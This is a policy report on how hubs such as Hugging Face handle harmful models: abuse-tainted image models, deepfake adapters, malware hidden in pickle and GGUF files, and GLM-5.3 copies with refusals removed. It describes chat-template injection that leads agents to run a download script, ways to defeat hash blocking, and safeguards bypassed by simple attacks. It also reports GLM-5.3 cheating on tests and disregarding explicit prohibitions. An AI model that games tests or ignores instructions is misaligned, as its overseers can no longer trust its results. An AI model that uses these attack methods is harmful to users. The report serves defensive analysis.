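The report recommended that, where feasible, hosts stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked added safety measures. According to Fortune (2023), Thiel wanted the old model to disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet. Stability AI, which had funded the model's development, replied that Runway had released version 1.5 and that Stability AI's own service used filters. On 29 December, nine days after the report came out, Thiel told Hendrix that he knew of no host that had removed any models.

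Runway deleted the model from Hugging Face on Thursday 29 August 2024, one day before LAION released the cleaned dataset. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* quotes Runway describing this as a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it no longer actively maintained. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company why the model was still public. His question or the coming announcement may have prompted the removal, but Runway has never said so. Its explanation is plausible, since the model was two years old and newer ones had overtaken it.

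The deletion had little visible effect. A Hugging Face account called SD v1.5, which describes its contents as "legacy deprecated" models, had posted a copy by 7 September. The site's download counter, which covers roughly a month, showed 3.77 million for that copy in April 2025 and 2.36 million that November. Downloads aren't a count of copies, but these figures are far higher than those for the mirror of WizardLM-2, which had fewer than 10,000 downloads a month.

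Other copies followed on Hugging Face. An account named flishh posted *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, labelled as a mirror of Runway's page, and one named ZXC172 posted *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, labelled as an archive made because Runway had taken the original down. Both were available in the summer of 2026. Users who followed old instructions found an error page and quickly learned where to go instead. In 2025, aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked how to get access to the missing model, and another user recommended the SD v1.5 account's copy because it had the same content.

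People who used the model to make abuse images probably noticed even less, because they already had what they needed and had no use for Runway's page. A case study by Thorn for Partnership on AI (November 2024) reports that derivatives of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on pornography were still the most popular way to make such images in dark web communities. Some offenders trained these derivatives further on real abuse images.

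An earlier and broader removal might have stopped more casual users, including the schoolchildren who, Thiel said, had used such models to make sexual images of classmates. It would have had to cover the derivatives, with every host deleting re-uploads as they appeared. Removal would have hindered some research. Thiel wanted certain researchers to keep access so they could study how the training data had affected the model, which a controlled archive could provide. Hobbyists with harmless projects would have lost a familiar tool, but by 2024 they had better ones.

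### NudeNet

In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P) announced that it had found child sexual abuse images in NudeNet, a dataset used to train nudity detectors. According to C3P's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset*, NudeNet contains more than 700,000 images from social media, image hosts and pornography sites. Using automated matching and manual review, C3P found nearly 680 images that it knew or suspected showed the abuse or exploitation of minors, including more than 120 of identified victims. That is about one image in 1,000, roughly 2,500 times the proportion found in LAION-5B. NudeNet also contained the images themselves, so everyone who downloaded the dataset had them immediately.

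Academic Torrents, which had also kept MS-Celeb-1M available, had offered NudeNet since June 2019. C3P sent the site a removal notice, and by the time of the announcement the images it had identified were no longer available there. According to *Incident 1349* in the AI Incident Database, the whole dataset was taken down. The site responded quickly to the complaint, but people had already been downloading the dataset for more than six years. Unlike LAION, C3P did not offer holders a cleaned list to compare with their copies, and people could still share existing copies by torrent.

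C3P found more than 250 academic works that had cited NudeNet, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. In a review of 50 of them, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. As with MS-Celeb-1M, the trained model had spread further than the data. The classifier's spread is less worrying than that of Stable Diffusion, because a classifier can't produce new images. The 13 groups that used the images have a more serious problem, since they may still have illegal files in storage.

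They also have reason to be nervous about coming forward. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Google banned a developer who came across such images. If that is what happens to people who find them, some holders will presumably delete their copies without telling anyone, and others will prefer not to check.

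## Removing models from hosting sites: sexual deepfakes and infected files

Academic Torrents removed images from NudeNet after a child-protection charity identified them as illegal. Hubs rarely get such a clear case. More often, someone complains that a model can produce harmful content or that a normal-looking file contains malware, and the hub's staff have to judge the complaint themselves. Hugging Face has faced both problems on a large scale.

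### What a hub can do

A hub controls its own pages, the files on its servers and the accounts that upload them. That gives its staff several options.

| Measure | Effect | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | Users must accept terms or get approval before downloading | Approved users can pass the files on |
| Label | Visitors see a warning | They can still download the files |
| Disable | The page stays up, but nobody can download from it | Existing copies still work |
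| Delete | The page and files disappear | Links break, and there is nowhere to put a warning |
| Ban the account | The uploader loses everything under that name | The uploader can register again |
| Block by hash | The hub rejects uploads identical to a removed file | A tiny change to the file defeats it |
| Scan | Software checks files for malicious code | New techniques get past it |

Labels are the weakest of these measures against dangerous files. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a model that Hugging Face had flagged as unsafe in May 2026 but still let people download. Loading it ran commands that searched the computer for sensitive files and contacted an outside server.

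Hugging Face's content policy forbids all sexual content involving minors, and other sexual content unless the people in it have explicitly consented. Hugging Face says in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it chose consent as a principle partly because the law was still changing. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, Hugging Face may remove or disable content and suspend or close accounts, and users can complain by email about a decision. Before uploading files that others could misuse, for example to generate child abuse material, users must take steps to reduce that risk. A separate rule bans malicious code, according to a summary in ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*.

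Anyone can report a Hugging Face repository from a menu on its page by picking a reason, such as an ethical or legal issue, and writing a description. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that this opens a public discussion, whereas a report about a comment goes to the moderation team. Public reports let the uploader respond and other users see the problem, but they are a poor way to report an abusive model because they also tell people where to find it. The company also accepts reports by email, which seems better in such cases.

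### GPT-4chan

Hugging Face first faced a public dispute of this kind in June 2022. Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning YouTuber, had fine-tuned GPT-J, an open-weight language model with 6 billion parameters, on more than three years of posts from 4chan's politics board, where racist abuse is common. He named the model GPT-4chan, used it to run bots that posted thousands of messages on the same board, and uploaded the weights to Hugging Face.

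The company first disabled the text box for trying the model on its page but left the weights up. It then restricted downloads, and within days disabled them completely. It kept the page, with a notice explaining what it considered misuse. Copies of the model have circulated by torrent and through the Internet Archive.

This takedown was better than Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM-2 because anyone who followed an old link found an explanation. It also showed that Hugging Face would remove a model because of its likely uses, without a copyright claim or court order. But the company did not turn the decision into a clear rule. It later launched a flagging feature for models and datasets, and its *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes weighing the tensions in each context. Judging case by case makes sense for an unusual experiment like GPT-4chan, but it works much less well when thousands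 of similar files arrive at once.

### From Civitai to Hugging Face

Civitai hosts image models and adapters. Many of the adapters taught a general image model to draw a particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) analysed the names, descriptions and tags of models on Civitai and Hugging Face and found nearly 35,000 variants for making deepfakes, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. According to Fraunhofer AISEC's summary of the study, 96% of the variants targeted women, and many showed an intent to produce sexual images without consent. A person with a good home graphics card could make such an adapter in about 15 minutes from as few as 20 photographs.

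In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models of real people. Users organised to save them, and in July 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 had reappeared on Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a public search tool that let people find a model in the archive without knowing which account held it.

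Most of the banned models appear not to have moved to Hugging Face, judging by the 5,000 compared with the earlier 35,000, although the two counts used different methods and some models may have gone elsewhere. The ban therefore probably reduced access somewhat, and would have reduced it more if Hugging Face had refused the archive, as its policy seemed to require.

Hugging Face's spokesperson asked Transformer to report any content that broke the rules. Transformer sent the addresses of the models it had found, and the company removed some of them. A hub that relies on journalists' reports will mostly remove only the models they report. Eleven months later, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* found that most of the users from the first investigation still had accounts, although some or all of their content was gone. Another user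 offered more than a dozen adapters for making nude images of political figures, including sitting members of Congress. The file names showed that the adapters were made for a model known mainly for pornography, so finding them didn't require difficult judgement.

### Image editors on Hugging Face's own servers

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, small web applications that users build and that run models for visitors. Switching off a Space is much like closing the Galactica demo, so the company has more control over Spaces than over files that people download.

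*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report for the non-profit AI Forensics, examined how the company used that control. On 25 June 2026 the researchers collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories. They had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked the finished image or video, and none checked the user's prompt or photograph.

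Bouchaud and Semenzin also tested the nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word request for the same picture topless, without trying to trick it. Seven complied. Some news reports mistakenly describe this as a test of the Spaces themselves. Switching off a Space would leave its model available.

AI Forensics set up its own image-editing Spaces to find out what visitors ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they received 1,081 different submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified the requests, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. Of the submissions, 73%, or about 790, were sexual. Of these sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the photograph, and 95% of those people were women. About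 53 of the sexual requests, or 6.7%, were classified as targeting a minor.

The true share may be lower than 73%, although Bouchaud and Semenzin call that figure a lower bound because they had not advertised their Spaces for sexual use. They recorded no accounts or internet addresses, so they could not tell how many people made the 1,081 submissions, and someone who got an error may have reworded the same request several times. It was also unclear how many of the photographs showed real people. But even if the true share were half as large, sexual editing would be a very common use of free image editors. The seven successful tests show that many requests would have worked elsewhere on the site.

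Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions before the magazine reported the study on 28 July. Its later reply is known mainly from a letter that Senator Maggie Hassan sent to Delangue two days afterwards (Joint Economic Committee, 2026). Citing WIRED, Hassan wrote that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers used and was working on it, but had said it was not technically possible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole platform. She asked what it had tried and how many tools it had removed. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's High Commissioner for Children referred the findings to the European Commission, the police and the media regulator.

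Bouchaud told WIRED that Hugging Face could easily filter what goes in and out. The company's objection has some force, because every Space is a separate program whose author decides how to handle prompts and images, so a single filter might miss many of them. But Hugging Face could find the Spaces that undress people without reading every prompt. On 5 August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically tests Spaces and lists those capable of producing such images. Hugging Face could run this kind of test on popular image editors and take down any Space that fails until its author adds a check. This would inconvenience people who use the editors for legitimate nude art, but they could still download the models and run them at home.

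### Why a small change defeats an exact hash

Hugging Face could stop people from uploading a removed adapter again by storing its hash and rejecting any file with the same hash. This takes little compute and almost never blocks the wrong file. With SHA-256, a common 256-bit hash function, the chance that two unrelated files share a hash is 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Like the exact hashes of images in LAION-5B, a model file's SHA-256 hash no longer matches after any change to the file. SHA-256 is designed to give very different results for similar inputs. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. On average, changing one bit of the input flips about half of the 256 output bits, so comparing hashes can't reveal that two files are nearly the same.

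Renaming a model file doesn't change its hash, but almost any other change does. An uploader can add a space to the description inside the file, round one of its billions of weights, or convert it to another format. The model will behave the same or almost the same, but the hub won't recognise the file by its hash. A hub could hash only the weights, so that editing the description made no difference, but rounding a single weight would still change the hash.

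Blocking by hash is still worth doing because many people re-upload files without changing them. It should work best in the first days after a removal, when most mirrors are exact copies, and less well against an organised group that knows about the block.

### How a model file can carry a program

A model can infect a computer when its file or repository contains something besides the weights that software treats as instructions. The weights are only numbers, which can't infect a computer on their own.

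The oldest way to infect a model file is through pickle, a format Python programs use to save data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and an attacker can add one that runs a program. The security company ReversingLabs found two such models that used an unusual kind of compression to avoid Hugging Face's scanner. The maintainers then fixed the scanner, according to GrackerAI's *Malicious ML Models on Hugging Face Exploit Broken Pickle Format*. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes another attacker who got past the scanners in March 2026 with an old variant of the format. The supposed language model contained no real weights, only a 10-kilobyte file that gave the attacker remote control of the victim's computer.

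Attackers can also put an ordinary program next to the model and persuade people to run it. In May 2026 somebody copied the description of a genuine OpenAI release into a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter and added a script that installed password-stealing software. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the repository was among the site's top trending when Hugging Face removed it. The Hacker News (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but the attackers probably inflated that number.

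Banning accounts does little to stop someone who is willing to open new ones. On 24 November 2026, an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole passwords and access keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The uploader returned under a new name within five hours. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day, and the security company that investigated found no sign of a real victim.

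### The scan of November 2026

Two days later, Düzgün, a security researcher who publishes through a project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November. All five were in GGUF, the usual format for running language models at home, and their uploaders advertised them as uncensored.

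A GGUF file starts with a table that lists where the weights are. Software such as llama.cpp reads the table and the weights and ignores anything after them, so an attacker can attach a program to the end without affecting the model. Most GGUF files also contain a chat template, a short script that turns the conversation into the exact text the model receives. An attacker can use the template to add instructions the user never sees.

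An account called Mir2k used both methods. On 22 and 24 November it uploaded two models with clean templates and a Windows program hidden at the end of each file. On 26 November it replaced the templates so that the models began every answer with a command for the user to run. Running the command started the hidden program, which could steal browser passwords, record the screen and use the computer to mine cryptocurrency. The other account, timdedid, targeted AI agents with permission to run commands. When a user's message contained "What is", timdedid's template added a false system instruction to download and run a script.

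It is not known how many people ran the command. Düzgün's headline refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the post explains that the number of downloads is not the number of people affected. Loading one of the files does not by itself infect a computer. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,946 of the downloads to Mir2k's models, and some of those came before the templates contained the command.

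The total of five understates the number of malicious files on Hugging Face, because the scan that ThreatRoundup describes centred on chat templates, of which it checked 572,184, and on data hidden after the weights. By May 2026, Protect AI, a company that scans models for Hugging Face, had found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to The Next Web (2026). Many of those issues are probably harmless, so the true number of malicious models is between five and 51,700.

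All five models were still online when Düzgün published the report. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, after 2,807 downloads. That is 379 more than in Düzgün's report, though some of the later downloads were probably by researchers who wanted to examine the files.

The takedown did not affect a copy on Ollama, another site for downloading models. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, checked the copy on 29 November without downloading it. The page showed 173 downloads, and the copy's SHA-256 hash matched that of one of the malicious files. If Hugging Face and Ollama had shared a list of hashes, Ollama could have blocked this copy automatically. But each time Mir2k changed a template, the file's hash also changed, so someone searching a company's computers for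 only the latest hashes would miss earlier downloads with the same hidden program.

| Malicious upload (2026) | Time online | Recorded downloads | Hugging Face's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake Qwen2 model, March | 3 days | 108 | Removed it after a report |
| Fake OpenAI privacy filter, May | About 18 hours | About 244,000, probably inflated | Removed it |
| Fake Llama model and related uploads, November | Less than a day | Not known | Disabled 13 repositories |
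| Mir2k and timdedid models, November | 4 to 7 days | 2,807 | Disabled five repositories |

### Updates that protect people who keep the file

Hugging Face can't delete an infected file from a user's computer, but other companies' software on that computer can make it harmless. The user is the victim and has every reason to install the fix. By contrast, someone who downloaded an adapter to make fake nude images of a classmate wants it to work and will avoid any update that stops it.

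The most dependable fix is to change the program that opens the file. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has by default refused to follow arbitrary instructions in a pickle file. With this default, opening an old malicious file that is still on the disk should produce an error instead of running the attacker's program. Safetensors, a newer format, has no place for such instructions, and its loader also rejects a file with extra data after the weights. The developers of llama.cpp could add a similar check for GGUF, perhaps starting with a warning in case some harmless files contain stray data.

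Scanners can also help, though Hugging Face's malware scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes, according to documentation cited by Cornelißen, and most useful language models are larger. Antivirus programs did not flag Mir2k's files at first, but Düzgün published detection rules that antivirus vendors can adopt. Once vendors add the rules in an ordinary update, their programs can find and quarantine the file on private computers that no hub can search. This is about as close to a recall as anyone can get without knowing who has the copies. Düzgün also released a free tool that removes the hidden data and suspicious template without changing the weights, so people can keep the model.

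Templates are harder to fix than hidden programs because they normally add instructions, and software can't easily distinguish malicious instructions from useful ones. The security company Pillar Security warned Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models at home, about the problem in June 2025. According to TechIntelPro, neither treated it as a direct vulnerability, and both left it to users to vet their models. The attacks came 17 months later. Showing users the full text the model receives, and asking before an agent runs a command, would have made both attacks much easier to notice.

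No update can undo an existing infection. Cornelißen advises people who ran the program to change their passwords from a clean computer and to reinstall Windows after saving any evidence. Someone has to give them this advice, but neither site can contact people who downloaded a public model without logging in.

### Who gets a deleted account's name?

Deleting an account can create a security problem because the account name is part of the address that programs use to fetch a model. If the hub lets someone else register the old name, that person can create a repository with the same model name and put any file there. Programs that use the old address will then fetch that file instead of stopping with an error. Hive Security lists this technique, known as namespace hijacking, among five main ways to attack people through model hubs.

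The danger affects large companies as well as hobbyists. In 2025, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks registered abandoned names on Hugging Face and ran their own code on Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms, which still listed the old models.

A popular model that its publisher has withdrawn is an especially attractive target for a takeover, because tutorials and old programs still point to it. Hugging Face could prevent such takeovers by never letting anyone reuse the name of an account that once held public models. A few new users would have to choose another name, which seems a minor inconvenience. Disabling a model has the same benefit as long as its page stays in place, which is another reason to prefer what Hugging Face did with GPT-4chan to deletion.

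Developers can protect themselves by specifying the exact version of the repository they want, using the long code the hub assigns to each version. If a stranger takes over the address, that version won't exist there, so the download will fail and the program will break instead of quietly loading an unknown file.

### Strict hubs and less visible sites

The usual objection to stricter hubs is that models will move to torrents, private chat groups or sites in countries with weak enforcement. Those places have no working complaint procedure and often no malware scanning. Researchers would also find the problem harder to track, since Hawkins and colleagues, AI Forensics and Düzgün all relied on information available on public hubs.

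This objection barely applies to infected files. An attacker needs strangers to find and trust the file, which is less likely on a hidden site. Fast removal and better scanning on large hubs should therefore reduce the number of victims, even if attackers keep trying.

The case for removing sexual deepfake models is less clear, but still strong. The models moved from Civitai to Hugging Face, a larger and more respectable hub, because Hugging Face let them in. If both had refused them, some users would have followed the models to a worse site and others would have lost interest. Suppose a fraction f of users follow, and each then does k times as much harm as before. Removal reduces the total harm whenever f × k is less than 1. If one user in five follows, each would have to do five times as much harm to cancel out the benefit, which seems unlikely when the main harm is making an image of someone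 they know.

Removal can also push people to be more discreet on the same site. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project, a research group, told WIRED that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people, but their sample pictures had become suggestive instead of explicit. Hugging Face will have trouble catching these by searching for obvious words. A simpler rule would ban adapters of identifiable people unless the uploader can show consent. Civitai went further and banned all of them. The consent rule would remove some harmless parodies, but moderators would not have to guess what each adapter is for.

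Language models whose refusals have been removed are the hardest case, because people use them for fiction and legitimate security testing as well as for crime. In July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). The company removed a copy of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for cyberattacks, but left similar ones up and did not explain why. Alan Woodward, a computer security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves, but that offering the finished models to everyone was different.

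## GLM-5.3 and the copies with its safeguards removed

GLM-5.3 is a language model for programming that can also find flaws in software and write exploits, programs that use those flaws to break in. The Chinese company Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu AI, released the model's weights in the summer of 2026. Z.ai recognised the danger beforehand and opened access in steps, but by October others were offering copies with the refusals removed.

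### A release in three steps

On Friday 14 August, Z.ai announced the model and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished its safety checks. It first gave selected security partners access in controlled settings, then launched a hosted service, and finally released the weights.

Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, who knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying a weight release. They also give Z.ai's results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations because the model lacks the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

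| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during the later stages of training. But according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. The company must therefore have expected this capability to improve, though the speed may have surprised it.

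Z.ai said it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run as separate software around a model, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The training is part of the weights, but users can remove its effect. Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users, a restriction it could enforce only on its own service.

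*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* calls these measures temporary guardrails and contrasts them with the permanent registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require of organisations using their most capable hacking models. On 17 August, while Z.ai was still withholding the weights, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with hacking skills. Z.ai released the weights around the end of the month under the permissive MIT licence.

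The delay did give Z.ai two weeks to change its mind. Microsoft had the same option with the 70B version of WizardLM-2, which it never uploaded.

### What outside testers found

Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) examined what the model could do and how well its safeguards held.

In the capability test, the model had to build working exploits for known flaws in web browsers. It succeeded in 12% of attempts. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) gives the count as 50 successes in 410 attempts, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier and restricted to trusted defenders. If both models had the same number of attempts, a difference of six could easily be chance.

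An attacker with a 12% success rate can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one working exploit 73% of the time. They probably aren't, since a model may exploit an easy flaw repeatedly and never succeed with a hard one. Known browser flaws usually have fixes, so these exploits mainly threaten people who haven't installed the fixes.

In the safeguards test, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Stokel-Walker reports that after the researchers removed GLM-5.3's restrictions, it complied with every harmful request in one set of tests.

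Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the danger. But other testers also found the model unusually capable. On 17 September the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In October the security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated attacks that drew on real incidents (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Each attack had several dependent stages, such as getting into one application and using it to reach other machines. GLM-5.3 completed three of the 13 attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

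Irregular tested the official release, which refused none of the tasks, so an attacker may have little need for a copy with the refusals removed. If the simulated scenarios made the work seem authorised, the model might refuse more often outside a test, but Anthropic's results suggest that such refusals would be easy to get around.

GLM-5.3 could be noticeably worse at attacking software it has never seen than its capability scores suggest. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. The model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even when Irregular explicitly prohibited it. Memorization may also have helped with Anthropic's browser flaws, since those were already known.

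### One removal in October

In early October, Hugging Face removed an altered copy of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber use. The site's content policy forbids models designed to gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A name like that makes it easy to decide that a model breaks this rule, whereas removing a model's refusals doesn't by itself prove that the uploader designed it for attacks.

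On 11 November, Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered another altered GLM-5.3, whose name did not mention attacks. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. In the uploader's own tests, it refused 7.5% of harmful requests. A different uploader's version was described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its makers claimed to have tested it on writing ransomware. Stokel-Walker also found uploaders marketing altered versions of other models for attacks.

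Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is just "an answering machine" and that people don't necessarily use it for harm. That is a reasonable defence of an altered model with no stated purpose, but a poor one for a model whose page advertises ransomware. Hugging Face could have removed all models advertised this way without settling the harder cases. Uploaders would choose blander names, as they did with deepfake models, but people searching for an attack tool would have more trouble finding one.

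Even a thorough clean-up would leave the official weights, from which a skilled person could make another altered version, as the MIT licence allows.

### Z.ai's advice for a release that goes wrong

In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), joint guidance for developers of the most capable open-weight models. It sorts models into three zones. Developers can release the weights of a green model in full, but should restrict or stage access to a yellow one and suspend the release of a red one. If a model turns out to be red after its release, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses".

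This is correct, but it gives little guidance on what to do. Elsewhere, Tse and colleagues list measures for after release: tracing derivatives by their fingerprints, marking AI-generated content, and having distribution platforms check users' identities and monitor use. They also mention shared systems for early warning and incident response, and proposals that developers prepare emergency plans. But they don't say who should decide that a released model has become red, how quickly that person must act, or what a hub should do with the copies it holds. The thresholds rest on a "holistic judgment" about where people use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how much harm society can absorb.

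If Z.ai had read Anthropic's results and concluded on 30 September that GLM-5.3 belonged in the red zone, it would have learned from the framework that Hugging Face and the companies running the model were now important. It would still have had to decide whether to ask Hugging Face to disable the official weights, every derivative, or only the versions advertised for attacks. A usable plan would name the person who makes that decision and the people to call at each hub and hosting company, and would include a list of the official files' hashes and a warning ready to send to software maintainers. Z.ai could have prepared all of this during the two weeks in August.

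The framework mentions GLM-5.3 only as an example of a staged release. It says a developer should judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could do with it after further training, and should release it in full only if the risk from uncensored copies is also acceptable. Tse and colleagues report no such assessment of GLM-5.3 and don't discuss its uncensored copies. OpenAI had at least described its worst-case tests when it released gpt-oss. Three of the framework's contributors work at Z.ai and could probably have explained how the company reached its decision.

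### Fixing the software under attack

Once a user installs a fix for a software flaw, exploits for that flaw fail no matter which model wrote them, so defenders don't have to find copies of the model. This is central to Lawfare's argument that governments should put less effort into requiring guardrails and more into securing computer systems, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle".

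Defenders need time to do this, and they gain some if they have capable models before attackers do. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders under Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured how long such a lead might last. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, Z.ai's previous model, and another Chinese model performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

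Z.ai's two-week delay is short by comparison. If defenders reported a batch of flaws on the first day and software maintainers fixed half of the remaining flaws every 30 days, they would have fixed 28% after two weeks, 94% after four months and 99% after seven. The rate is invented, and real defenders would need time to find the flaws first, but at most plausible rates much of the work would remain after two weeks.

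According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai also offered some direct help through its "Open Source Shield" programme, which was to audit selected open-source projects and give defenders access to the model. An audit protects people only after maintainers fix the flaws it finds and users install the fixes.

Publishing a fix creates a risk, because attackers can compare the old and new code to find the flaw. A model that writes exploits for known flaws shortens the time users have to update. Browsers that update automatically should be fairly well protected. Old routers and hospital equipment may never get a fix, in which case their owners can only disconnect or replace them.

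### Hosting companies and signs of misuse

Most people can't run GLM-5.3 at home. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* puts the model at 320 billion parameters, though other published counts differ. At that size, the weights would take up about 160 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. Other people would have to use a company that runs the model for them.

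A company that hosts the model can check who its customers are, screen their requests and close accounts, as Z.ai can on its own service. It can also decline to offer versions with the safeguards removed. These measures would stop some of the less skilled attackers if most hosts adopted them. They would not stop someone who rents a bare server and installs the model there, because server companies don't normally inspect what their customers run.

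Z.ai can't see what people do with downloaded copies, so it has to look for indirect signs. Tse and colleagues suggest watching how people abuse comparable closed models, tracking derivatives on public hubs and sharing warnings between companies. These methods may reveal a new kind of attack, but they will rarely identify the copy behind it.

On 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3. According to Blanco, Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is not long for investigators to discover an attack and trace its tools. As with the LLaMA leak, attackers also had no reason to say which model they used.

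### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Training a model to refuse leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so people can still obtain that knowledge from a copy with the safeguards removed. If the developer removes the relevant material from the data before training, such a copy will contain less of it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text about biological threats from the data for some of them. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, using 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). This was over ten times as much training as models with protections added afterward could resist. The researchers saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

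Casper and colleagues report that this filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training but also discarded many harmless documents. Even when filtering works, the model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies in a prompt or through a search tool. When OpenAI tested filtering on gpt-oss, it had little effect. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering, and less well for narrow topics or general tendencies such as toxicity.

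Hacking is difficult to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a useful one.

Where filtering works, its effect should outlast refusals, because removing refusals can't restore skills the model never learned. Anyone who wants those skills has to train them in.

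Filtering the text used for early training might not have made GLM-5.3 substantially less dangerous. According to its model card, Z.ai started from the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Z.ai would have had to drop or change the hacking exercises, which would probably also have made the model worse at finding flaws for defenders.

### Safeguards that are harder to remove

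Developers can also try to make a finished model resist tampering, so that removing its safeguards costs nearly as much as training a new one, but progress has been disappointing. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues cite experiments in which these methods only hid the knowledge, and researchers recovered it with very little further training. They also warn that common tests can overstate how durable these protections are.

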